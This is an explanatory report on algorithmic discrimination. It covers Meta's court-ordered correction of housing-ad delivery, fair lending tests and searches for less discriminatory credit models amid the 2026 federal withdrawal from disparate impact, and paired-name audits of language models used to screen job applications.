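In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a federal lawsuit over its housing adverts by agreeing to bring their audiences close to demographic parity, with numerical targets and an outside reviewer. Meta had less freedom than Amsterdam, which chose its own measure of fairness and could stop when the results were bad. The reviewer found that Meta met the targets. Independent researchers also found that the demographic gaps had shrunk, but that the same advertising budget now reached fewer people.

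### How a neutral advert reaches an unequal audience

On Facebook, the advertiser decides who may see an advert and the platform decides who does. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, the adverts that could fill it compete in an automatic auction. The advert with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click on an advert for a flat, and the platform predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men would click. Ignoring advert quality, the advert is worth 20 cents in an auction to reach a woman and 10 cents in an auction to reach a man. If the best rival advert is always worth 15 cents, the landlord wins every auction for women and loses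 every auction for men, despite having asked to reach both.

Prices can skew an audience too. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an advert with a small budget will lose more of those auctions and end up with a mostly male audience.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed that both effects occur in practice. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts, varying one feature at a time. When they raised only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45%. With the same budget and targeting, an advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female.

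The image mattered most. To test whether users' reactions or Facebook's own predictions were responsible, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Among all US adults, the audience for adverts with "male" pictures was still about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones. Users couldn't see the pictures, so software must have classified them and steered the adverts accordingly.

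Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race is on the public record. They chose Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, so that Facebook's breakdown of the audience by region also gave its breakdown by race. They ran adverts for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and targeting. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

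The audiences for housing adverts also varied, from 51% Black to over 72%. A control advert that only linked to Google also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so a departure from 50% doesn't by itself show that an advert's content skewed its delivery. The evidence for skew comes from the differences between adverts that faced identical competition. The study covered only the researchers' own adverts, so it doesn't show how large the skew was for housing or job adverts in general.

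### What Meta agreed to

In an earlier settlement with private plaintiffs, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. That settlement did not change the advert auction. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, a separate case began in August 2018, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery. The case reached federal court in June 2022 as the Justice Department's first on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

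The US Department of Justice alleged disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits such as race and sex. It also alleged disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. Meta settled at once and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to people on a list they supplied, and it had to build a system to correct the delivery of housing adverts. If the department had judged the system inadequate, the settlement would have lapsed and the case would have gone to court.

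### Measuring and moving the audience

Meta's engineers described the result, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), in a paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It compares two distributions. The eligible ratio $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of the audience that the advertiser targeted, with each person weighted by how many adverts of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio $d_g$ is the group's share of the impressions, or showings, of this advert. The variance, which is unrelated to the statistical term, is half the sum of the differences:

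$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

This is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match. Suppose the eligible audience for the landlord's advert is 50% women, but women receive 650 of its first 1,000 impressions. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.50-0.65| + |0.50-0.35|\right) = 0.15$$

If the system brings women's share down to 56%, the variance falls to 6%, which is within the settlement's 10% limit but not its stricter 5% limit.

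Meta gets users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and postcodes. It counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to each count to protect privacy, so the measurements are least reliable for adverts with few impressions.

To change the audience, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid. In the landlord's auctions, a multiplier of 1.6 for men would raise the advert's value from 10 cents to 16, enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.7 for women would cut it from 20 cents to 14, and the advert would lose. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the user, learned from clicks on adverts, and a signal of which groups have been shown the advert too little so far. It doesn't receive anyone's sex or race, so the correction can work only if the summary acts as a proxy for them. Proxies also helped to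 create the disparity that Meta is correcting.

In a two-week live test, a version that could only raise bids cut the share of adverts above the 10% limit by 54% for sex and 30% for race. A version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Lowering bids reduces variance effectively, but it does not show the advert to anyone new.

Timmaraju and colleagues say their aim can be read as demographic parity or as equal opportunity, depending on whether the targeted users count as "qualified" for the advert. Parity is the better description, because an advertiser's targeting is a rough guess at who might be interested, and nobody records who wanted the flat or could afford it. The usual objection, that parity ignores real differences between groups, is also weaker for an advert than for a loan or a job, since an advert only gives people the chance to apply.

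### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement requires only a set share of housing adverts, called coverage, to meet a limit. The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent.

| | Target, adverts with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 | Result |
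|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all eight. It had improved since early 2023, when Guidehouse found that 77.2% of the larger adverts were within the 10% limit for race, above the interim target of 72.2%.

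Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the reviewer calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data. To estimate race, Meta assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is at least 50%. Guidehouse found that coverage was sensitive to this rule but accepted it as standard practice.

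The limits also allow large disparities. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, a variance of 10% allows a split of 60 to 40, an impact ratio of 0.67. The measure can also miss the complete exclusion of a small group. If 10% of an advert's eligible audience is Black and the platform shows it to no Black users, the variance is exactly 10% and the advert passes. It would fail the 5% limit, but the settlement allows almost two in five of the larger adverts to exceed that limit for race.

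Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identified two more gaps. First, the settlement measures variance by impressions rather than by people reached. An advert that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women. Second, coverage gives every advert equal weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta does this, but the targets would not prevent it.

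### An outside test

Imana and colleagues then tested the system as ordinary advertisers. Meta switches it on when an advertiser declares that an advert is for housing, so the researchers ran each advert twice, once with that declaration and once without. Real housing adverts must carry the declaration, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead. They repeated each comparison on three audiences of North Carolina voters, once to measure sex and once to measure race, which gave 36 pairs. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

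With the system, the variance for race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% without the system for 15 of the 18 adverts.

This result is partly circular. Only Meta knows the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts, which was 42% Black and 58% white. Those adverts were therefore bound to look close to the target. But a second estimate, based on how many people on the researchers' lists had Meta accounts, gave 43% and 57%, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact.

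Adverts under the correction system reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. Advertisers paid the extra without knowing it, because Meta does not tell them how the system changes their bids. The two versions of each advert ran on separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, which means competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference in individual pairs. It is less likely to explain a consistent difference across 36 pairs.

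### Levelling down

A platform can close a gap by giving more to the group that had less, or by levelling down, which means giving less to the group that had more. The variance formula does not distinguish between the two.

| | Impressions to women | Impressions to men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 650 | 350 | 15% |
| Level up | 650 | 650 | 0% |
| Redistribute | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Level down | 350 | 350 | 0% |

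In the last row, women lose 300 impressions and men gain none, yet the advert gets a perfect score. The settlement allows this because it does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Upturn (2025), a US non-profit, also criticises this gap.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs for the hair product, which they had expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. In four pairs, both groups in the comparison (Black and white users, or women and men) saw less of the advert once the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a corresponding gain for the other. These six runs of one advert prove that levelling down can happen, but they are too few to show how often it happens to housing adverts.

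Levelling down can help some people. Only one household can rent a flat, so if fewer women see the advert, a man who does see it has a better chance of renting the flat. This benefit disappears when the landlord has many flats to fill, and the people who no longer hear about the flats lose out either way.

The losses also seem avoidable. The researchers split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. But equal spending does not guarantee equal audiences, and the method requires someone to sort users by race and sex. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options to do this. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could sort users itself, using the estimates of race it already makes. But the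 government's original complaint accused Meta of disparate treatment for classifying users by protected traits, so Meta would need assurance that it could lawfully do so to widen access.

### Job and credit adverts, and the end of the term

The settlement covers only housing. Meta announced plans in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system voluntarily to job and credit adverts, and it later did so, but without the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues found that the system had a much weaker effect on these adverts. The audience for their hair advert was 60% to 65% Black with no correction, 43% to 44% when they declared it as a housing advert, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert. In the job and credit tests, the variance stayed above the 10% limit. They again tested only one advert on three audiences, but the difference was large and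 appeared every time.

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The latest review on its case page, last updated in January 2025, covers May to August 2024. Job and credit adverts never had such oversight. The paired test needs only an advertiser's account and public voter records, so outsiders can use it to check whether the corrections continue without a court order.

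## Credit models and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

Meta corrected its housing adverts under a court order, but many US lenders have tested their credit models for decades because government examiners ask to see the results. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this testing. Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a team that checks for discrimination.

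The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every type of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. Federal regulations under both laws recognised disparate impact claims until July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other financial regulators can examine a lender without a complaint, while the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. Staff told Black and colleagues that they worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits.

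### Measuring gaps in approvals and prices

Lenders compare approval rates with the impact ratio. An interest rate or a risk score is a number, not a yes or no, so for these they use the standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_b}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are the two groups' averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across all applicants. If Black borrowers pay 22% interest on average, white borrowers pay 20% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the result is 0.25. Adding the same amount to every score does not change this result, but it would change the ratio of average scores in New York City's draft rules.

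A tester needs to measure gaps in both approvals and prices because the same model can produce either. A bank that refuses anyone whose rate would exceed 20% turns away many high-risk applicants, so a gap in risk scores appears in its approvals. If the bank were willing to lend at rates up to 35%, it would approve most of those applicants, and the gap would appear in its prices.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

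Outside the mortgage market, lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race. Most estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB described in a 2014 paper on its own methods. BISG starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For surname $s$ and neighbourhood $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(G=a \mid s,z) = \frac{P(G=a \mid s)\,P(z \mid G=a)}{\sum_b P(G=b \mid s)\,P(z \mid G=b)}$$

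where $P(z \mid G=a)$ is the share of all people in group $a$ who live in that neighbourhood. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 people from each other group. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its neighbourhood rate gives $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ for Black, 0.6 for white and 0.1 for other groups, which add up to 1.9. Dividing each product by 1.9 gives the applicant a 63% chance of being Black, a 32% chance of being white and a 5% chance of belonging to another group.

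A tester can count this person as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one, or assign people to a group only when the probability is above a cut-off such as 80%, which would leave this person out. Both methods can distort the measured gap. Suppose a lender has 200 Black and 200 white applicants. Half of each group live in segregated areas, where BISG identifies their race with certainty. The rest live in a mixed area, where BISG gives everyone a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white. The lender approves 80% of white applicants everywhere.

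| Black applicants approved | True impact ratio | Proportional weights | 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in both areas | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 60% in segregated areas, 80% in the mixed area | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In the first row, proportional weights split the mixed area's approvals evenly between the groups, which hides the gap there. In the second row, the cut-off discards the area with no gap. Proportional weights are accurate if approvals don't depend on race among people with the same BISG estimate. If Black applicants do worse than white applicants with the same estimate, the weights understate the gap. A lender that has only the estimates cannot tell which case applies.

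### What Upstart's monitor found

The most detailed public test of a working credit model concerns Upstart, a company whose software assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended minority-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model and publish the results. The CFPB had separately required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models.

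Before the monitor began testing, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the others. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its tests could not measure how much this change helped.

The monitor found no single input that served mainly as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out proxies that the model created internally by combining inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that Black applicants' impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022. The public reports withhold the exact figure. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their impact ratio stayed above 0.90. Interest rates were higher for Black, Hispanic and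 female applicants, but every standardized mean difference was below the monitor's limit of 0.30.

The monitor chose a threshold of 0.90 rather than the 0.8 used in employment because a lender can rebuild an automated model and measure the effect far more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. It also compared all applicants without adjusting for their credit records, because adjusting would have treated the existing credit criteria as unavoidable, when the purpose was to find out whether other criteria would work equally well. Upstart responded publicly, in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that lower approval rates for Black applicants were "an industry-wide challenge".

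### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

The number of people a lender accepts from a group equals the number who would repay, minus the repayers it wrongly refuses, plus the defaulters it wrongly accepts. Two models that make the same number of mistakes can therefore accept very different numbers of people from each group. In this example, each group again has 100 applicants, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay.

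| | Model X, group A | Model X, group B | Model Y, group A | Model Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Defaulters accepted | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total accepted | 65 | 35 | 55 | 45 |

Both models reject 25 applicants who would have repaid and approve 25 who would default, so if all loans were identical, a lender would earn the same with either model. But the impact ratio is 0.54 for Model X and 0.82 for Model Y.

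Ordinary training minimizes errors without regard to whom they affect. Many models come close to the minimum, and arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used in training or which of two overlapping variables the model relies on, determine which one the developer gets. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that almost every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that the law should require companies to look for one because plaintiffs are poorly placed to do so.

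Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about search for alternatives by removing one variable at a time, retraining the model and measuring the gap again. This can miss many alternatives. If two variables carry nearly the same information, removing either one changes little, because the model relies on the other. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

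Comparing candidate models requires race data, even though the finished model doesn't use race. Many lenders fear that using the data this way could count as disparate treatment, so they often keep it from the people who build models. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after it failed a test but were not allowed to see the results. Another lender gave its developers a tool that reported bias but limited how often they could run it, so that they couldn't work out applicants' race by trial and error.

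### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart's monitor searched combinations of variables and training settings. It ruled out any model that created a significant new gap for another group and identified two leading candidates.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

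Model 2 raised the impact ratio for Black applicants. Model 4 raised it further, and every group's ratio reached at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model because more people would have taken loans. The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are correct, which biases them against any model whose predictions differ.

The monitor set the acceptable amount of extra error by looking at the uncertainty in the existing model's accuracy. Upstart divides its past loans into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out and repeats this for each part. With five parts, the standard error of the average result was 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty when it launched a model, so an alternative within 10 points should serve the business as well. Model 2 met this threshold, but Model 4 did not. By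 then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions rather than Model 2. The monitor therefore never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, a flaw that would have ruled it out.

Upstart rejected this standard because the company compares models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's error on five parts of the data is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative passes the monitor's test with an average of 505. Upstart would conclude from the five differences that the alternative is worse.

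Upstart's test is better for determining which model is more accurate, since it removes the variation that both models share. But a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The monitor's interval is an imperfect guide to whether a difference matters, because the interval also depends on how the tester measures. With 15 parts instead of five, the interval shrinks to about 5 points, and Model 2 only just passes.

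A trial on later loans provided better evidence. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The trial used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the monitor had used some later data to choose the variables, so the result is suggestive at best.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse over accuracy. Upstart had adopted the 0.90 threshold and nearly all the other recommendations, but argued that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, because the developer has already tuned the original model for accuracy.

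Other lenders face the same dispute. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common standards for an alternative model: it performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, within the current model's margin of error, or better than an earlier version of the lender's system. Executives usually make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed complained of a double standard, in which a lender lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it but rejects an alternative that would narrow a racial gap with a much smaller loss.

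### What a search can prove

A lender that finds no less discriminatory alternative may not have searched thoroughly enough. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) addresses this problem with a method that searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The method looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups among those whose false positive and false negative rates are no higher than those of the lender's model. If the search finishes, it either finds the best alternative or proves that no linear model qualifies.

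The researchers ran 18 audits on three public datasets, using two types of baseline model and three sets of lending conditions. In one audit, a standard model's rate of wrongful refusals differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with short credit histories and everyone else. The search found a model with a gap of 3.3 points and slightly lower error rates overall. It found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and the improvement carried over to new data in 15. In the three audits of a random forest on German credit data, however, the alternative qualified only because the researchers had loosened the accuracy limits, and they concluded that no true linear alternative existed. This conclusion applies only to linear models and that dataset.

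A thorough search also risks memorising the records it is given. The audits of the German data used about 200 records with 56 variables, and several of the alternatives refused no repayers at all, which suggests that the search had partly memorised the records. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give an extreme example in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A plaintiff with the lender's data could write a rule that accepts exactly the past borrowers who repaid and everyone who applied later. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the past borrowers and show no gap between groups among the later applicants, but it would be useless to a lender. They conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants, partly by whether it is much more complex than the original.

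Laufer and his co-authors also tested the defence that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. They measured a rule's usefulness as $U = TPR - \lambda\,FPR$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an equally useful rule with no gap in selection rates exists whenever $U$ is at most

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right)(p_1 - p_2)$$

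Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ is the number of repayers and $n_-$ is the number of defaulters. In the example with Models X and Y, with $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 0.8. Both models have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, so their usefulness is 0.5. A lender's model would need rates of about 90% and 10% before some gap became unavoidable at that level of accuracy. But constructing the rule in the proof requires knowing who will repay, so the proof shows that an alternative can exist without showing that a lender could find one.

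Finding the smallest gap is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every large case. But Laufer and colleagues proved that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the smallest gap as it liked, so NP-hardness is a weak excuse for not searching.

They then tried the simplest search, which retrains a model on up to 100 random samples of the data and keeps the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. On US income data, this cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree and 1 point for a random forest, which also became slightly more useful. On the smaller German dataset, the reductions were not statistically significant. Even in the successful random forest search, the chosen version had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a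 model that later turns out to be fairer, and a court that penalised this would discourage searching.

### The federal reversal

These searches matter legally only where a lender can be liable for disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs* since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July, as part of a wider federal withdrawal from disparate impact. In an opinion of 12 June, the Justice Department agreed that the act does not cover disparate impact. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently by race or sex, or intentionally use a neutral criterion as a proxy for such traits.

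The CFPB argued mainly that the effects test conflicts with the wording of the act, and that bringing the regulation into line with the act mattered more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old reading. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objects that courts and regulators had read the act as allowing the test for five decades, that Congress had amended the act several times without correcting them, and that a Senate report from the 1970s endorsed the approach in *Griggs*.

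Whether the credit act covers disparate impact claims depends on a test from *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that a discrimination law covers these claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if allowing them fits the law's purpose. Title VII includes the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", and the Fair Housing Act has "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB's strongest point is that the credit act has no similar phrase. NCLC replies that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the Court was interpreting similar language in *Griggs*.

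In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule contradicts the act, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate and that the agency failed to answer many of the objections it received. The public had 32 days to comment and sent more than 60,000 responses. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the act itself, but they would have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread it.

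The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes that widen access to credit. During its dispute with the monitor, Upstart had proposed a similar programme that would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged groups identified by neighbourhood.

### What still applies

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision allowing these claims. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers depend mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a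 disparate impact may be unlawful there.

Massachusetts had already used its law against a credit model in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2023, Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, which raised a risk of discrimination by national origin. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing its models. Using a college's default rate, like using Upstart's education data, means judging applicants partly by what other people from the same college did. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Earnest could have predicted defaults as well without that rate.

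State lawsuits may not replace federal supervision. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the lender would not review its models without the legal risk, and that it searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. States can sue national banks under their own lending laws, but federal law generally bars states from examining them.

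## Language models that screen job applications

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model usually rents the model from a developer. It usually cannot retrain the model and compare versions when it finds a racial gap, as a lender can with its credit model, and can change little except the prompt, the written instructions it sends. Anyone with access to the model can still test it by sending the same résumé under different names and comparing the answers, and researchers have made millions of such requests. In simple tests, recent models treat Black and white names, and male and female names, almost alike, and most of the remaining gaps favour Black and female candidates. The gaps can be much larger when the prompt resembles one an employer might use.

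### Changing only the name

Economists developed this kind of paired test for human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a US experiment with more than 83,000 fictitious applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. To test a language model, the names must be ones the model associates with a group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from lists based on voter and mortgage records, and adds surnames from the census.

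A paired test checks whether a model's decision changes when only the applicant's name changes, while New York City's audits compare selection rates among different people. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 60 have a relevant degree, compared with 40 in group B. Of those without a degree, 10 in group A and 20 in group B have long experience. Model 1 selects everyone with a degree. Model 2 also selects people with long experience but no degree if their names suggest group B. An audit would find unequal selection rates for Model 1 (60% and 40%) and equal rates for Model 2 (60% each), but a paired test would detect different treatment only in Model 2.

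| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Selected from group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Impact ratio (B to A) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Decisions that change if the name signals the other group | 0 of 200 | 30 of 200 |

Model 1 passes the paired test and fails demographic parity, while Model 2 does the opposite. An employer could defend Model 1 by showing that the job requires the degree, but using Model 2 would be disparate treatment.

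*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) measures both effects by splitting a gap in selection rates into a part due to qualifications and a part due to names and addresses. With Model 2, a group B name raises the selection rate from 60% to 70% for people with group A's qualifications and from 40% to 60% for people with group B's, an average gain of 15 points. Averaged the same way, the difference in qualifications lowers group B's rate by 15 points, so the total gap is zero. Yu and colleagues built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics so that qualifications would vary between groups as they do among real workers. They tested eight models and found five patterns of discrimination that a comparison of overall results would not reveal.

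### Tests of recent models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most careful recent test. It sent each of 12 résumés under 40 names to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. The study ran the same tests on loan applications and emergency medical cases, for a total of 40,726 requests.

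Of the 36 planned comparisons, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. None was significant after correcting for this. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black names received ratings 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

A finding of no gap means little unless the test could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the medical rankings. Their method measured a gap of 0.5 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.1 or less. The hiring sample was larger, so they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 positions.

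In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models using 6,006 real job adverts. They gave each model the employer, title and location from an advert, along with a candidate profile, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, and the two profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name signalled a Black or a white candidate.

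Only the pairs with different answers reveal a preference. If the white candidate alone succeeds in $b$ of $n$ pairs and the Black candidate alone succeeds in $c$, the gap and McNemar's test statistic are

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names, and the statistic was 186, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The table shows six of the models. Positive numbers indicate gaps in favour of white or male names, and an asterisk marks gaps significant at the 1% level.

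| Model | Release | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favoured white or male names. It was also the only model from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about that generation. Most gaps are far too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted only a quarter of candidates, so its gap of 5.8 percentage points gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.8.

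The average gap can also be near zero when many individual decisions differ. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), but these favoured white and Black candidates about equally often. Some of the differences may be random variation in the model's output, and others may be reactions to particular names. In either case, the applicants in those pairs got different answers for no good reason.

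One model, Qwen3.5, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one point, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in any model. A slight preference can change a yes-or-no decision only for borderline candidates, and a set of 12 résumés may contain few of them.

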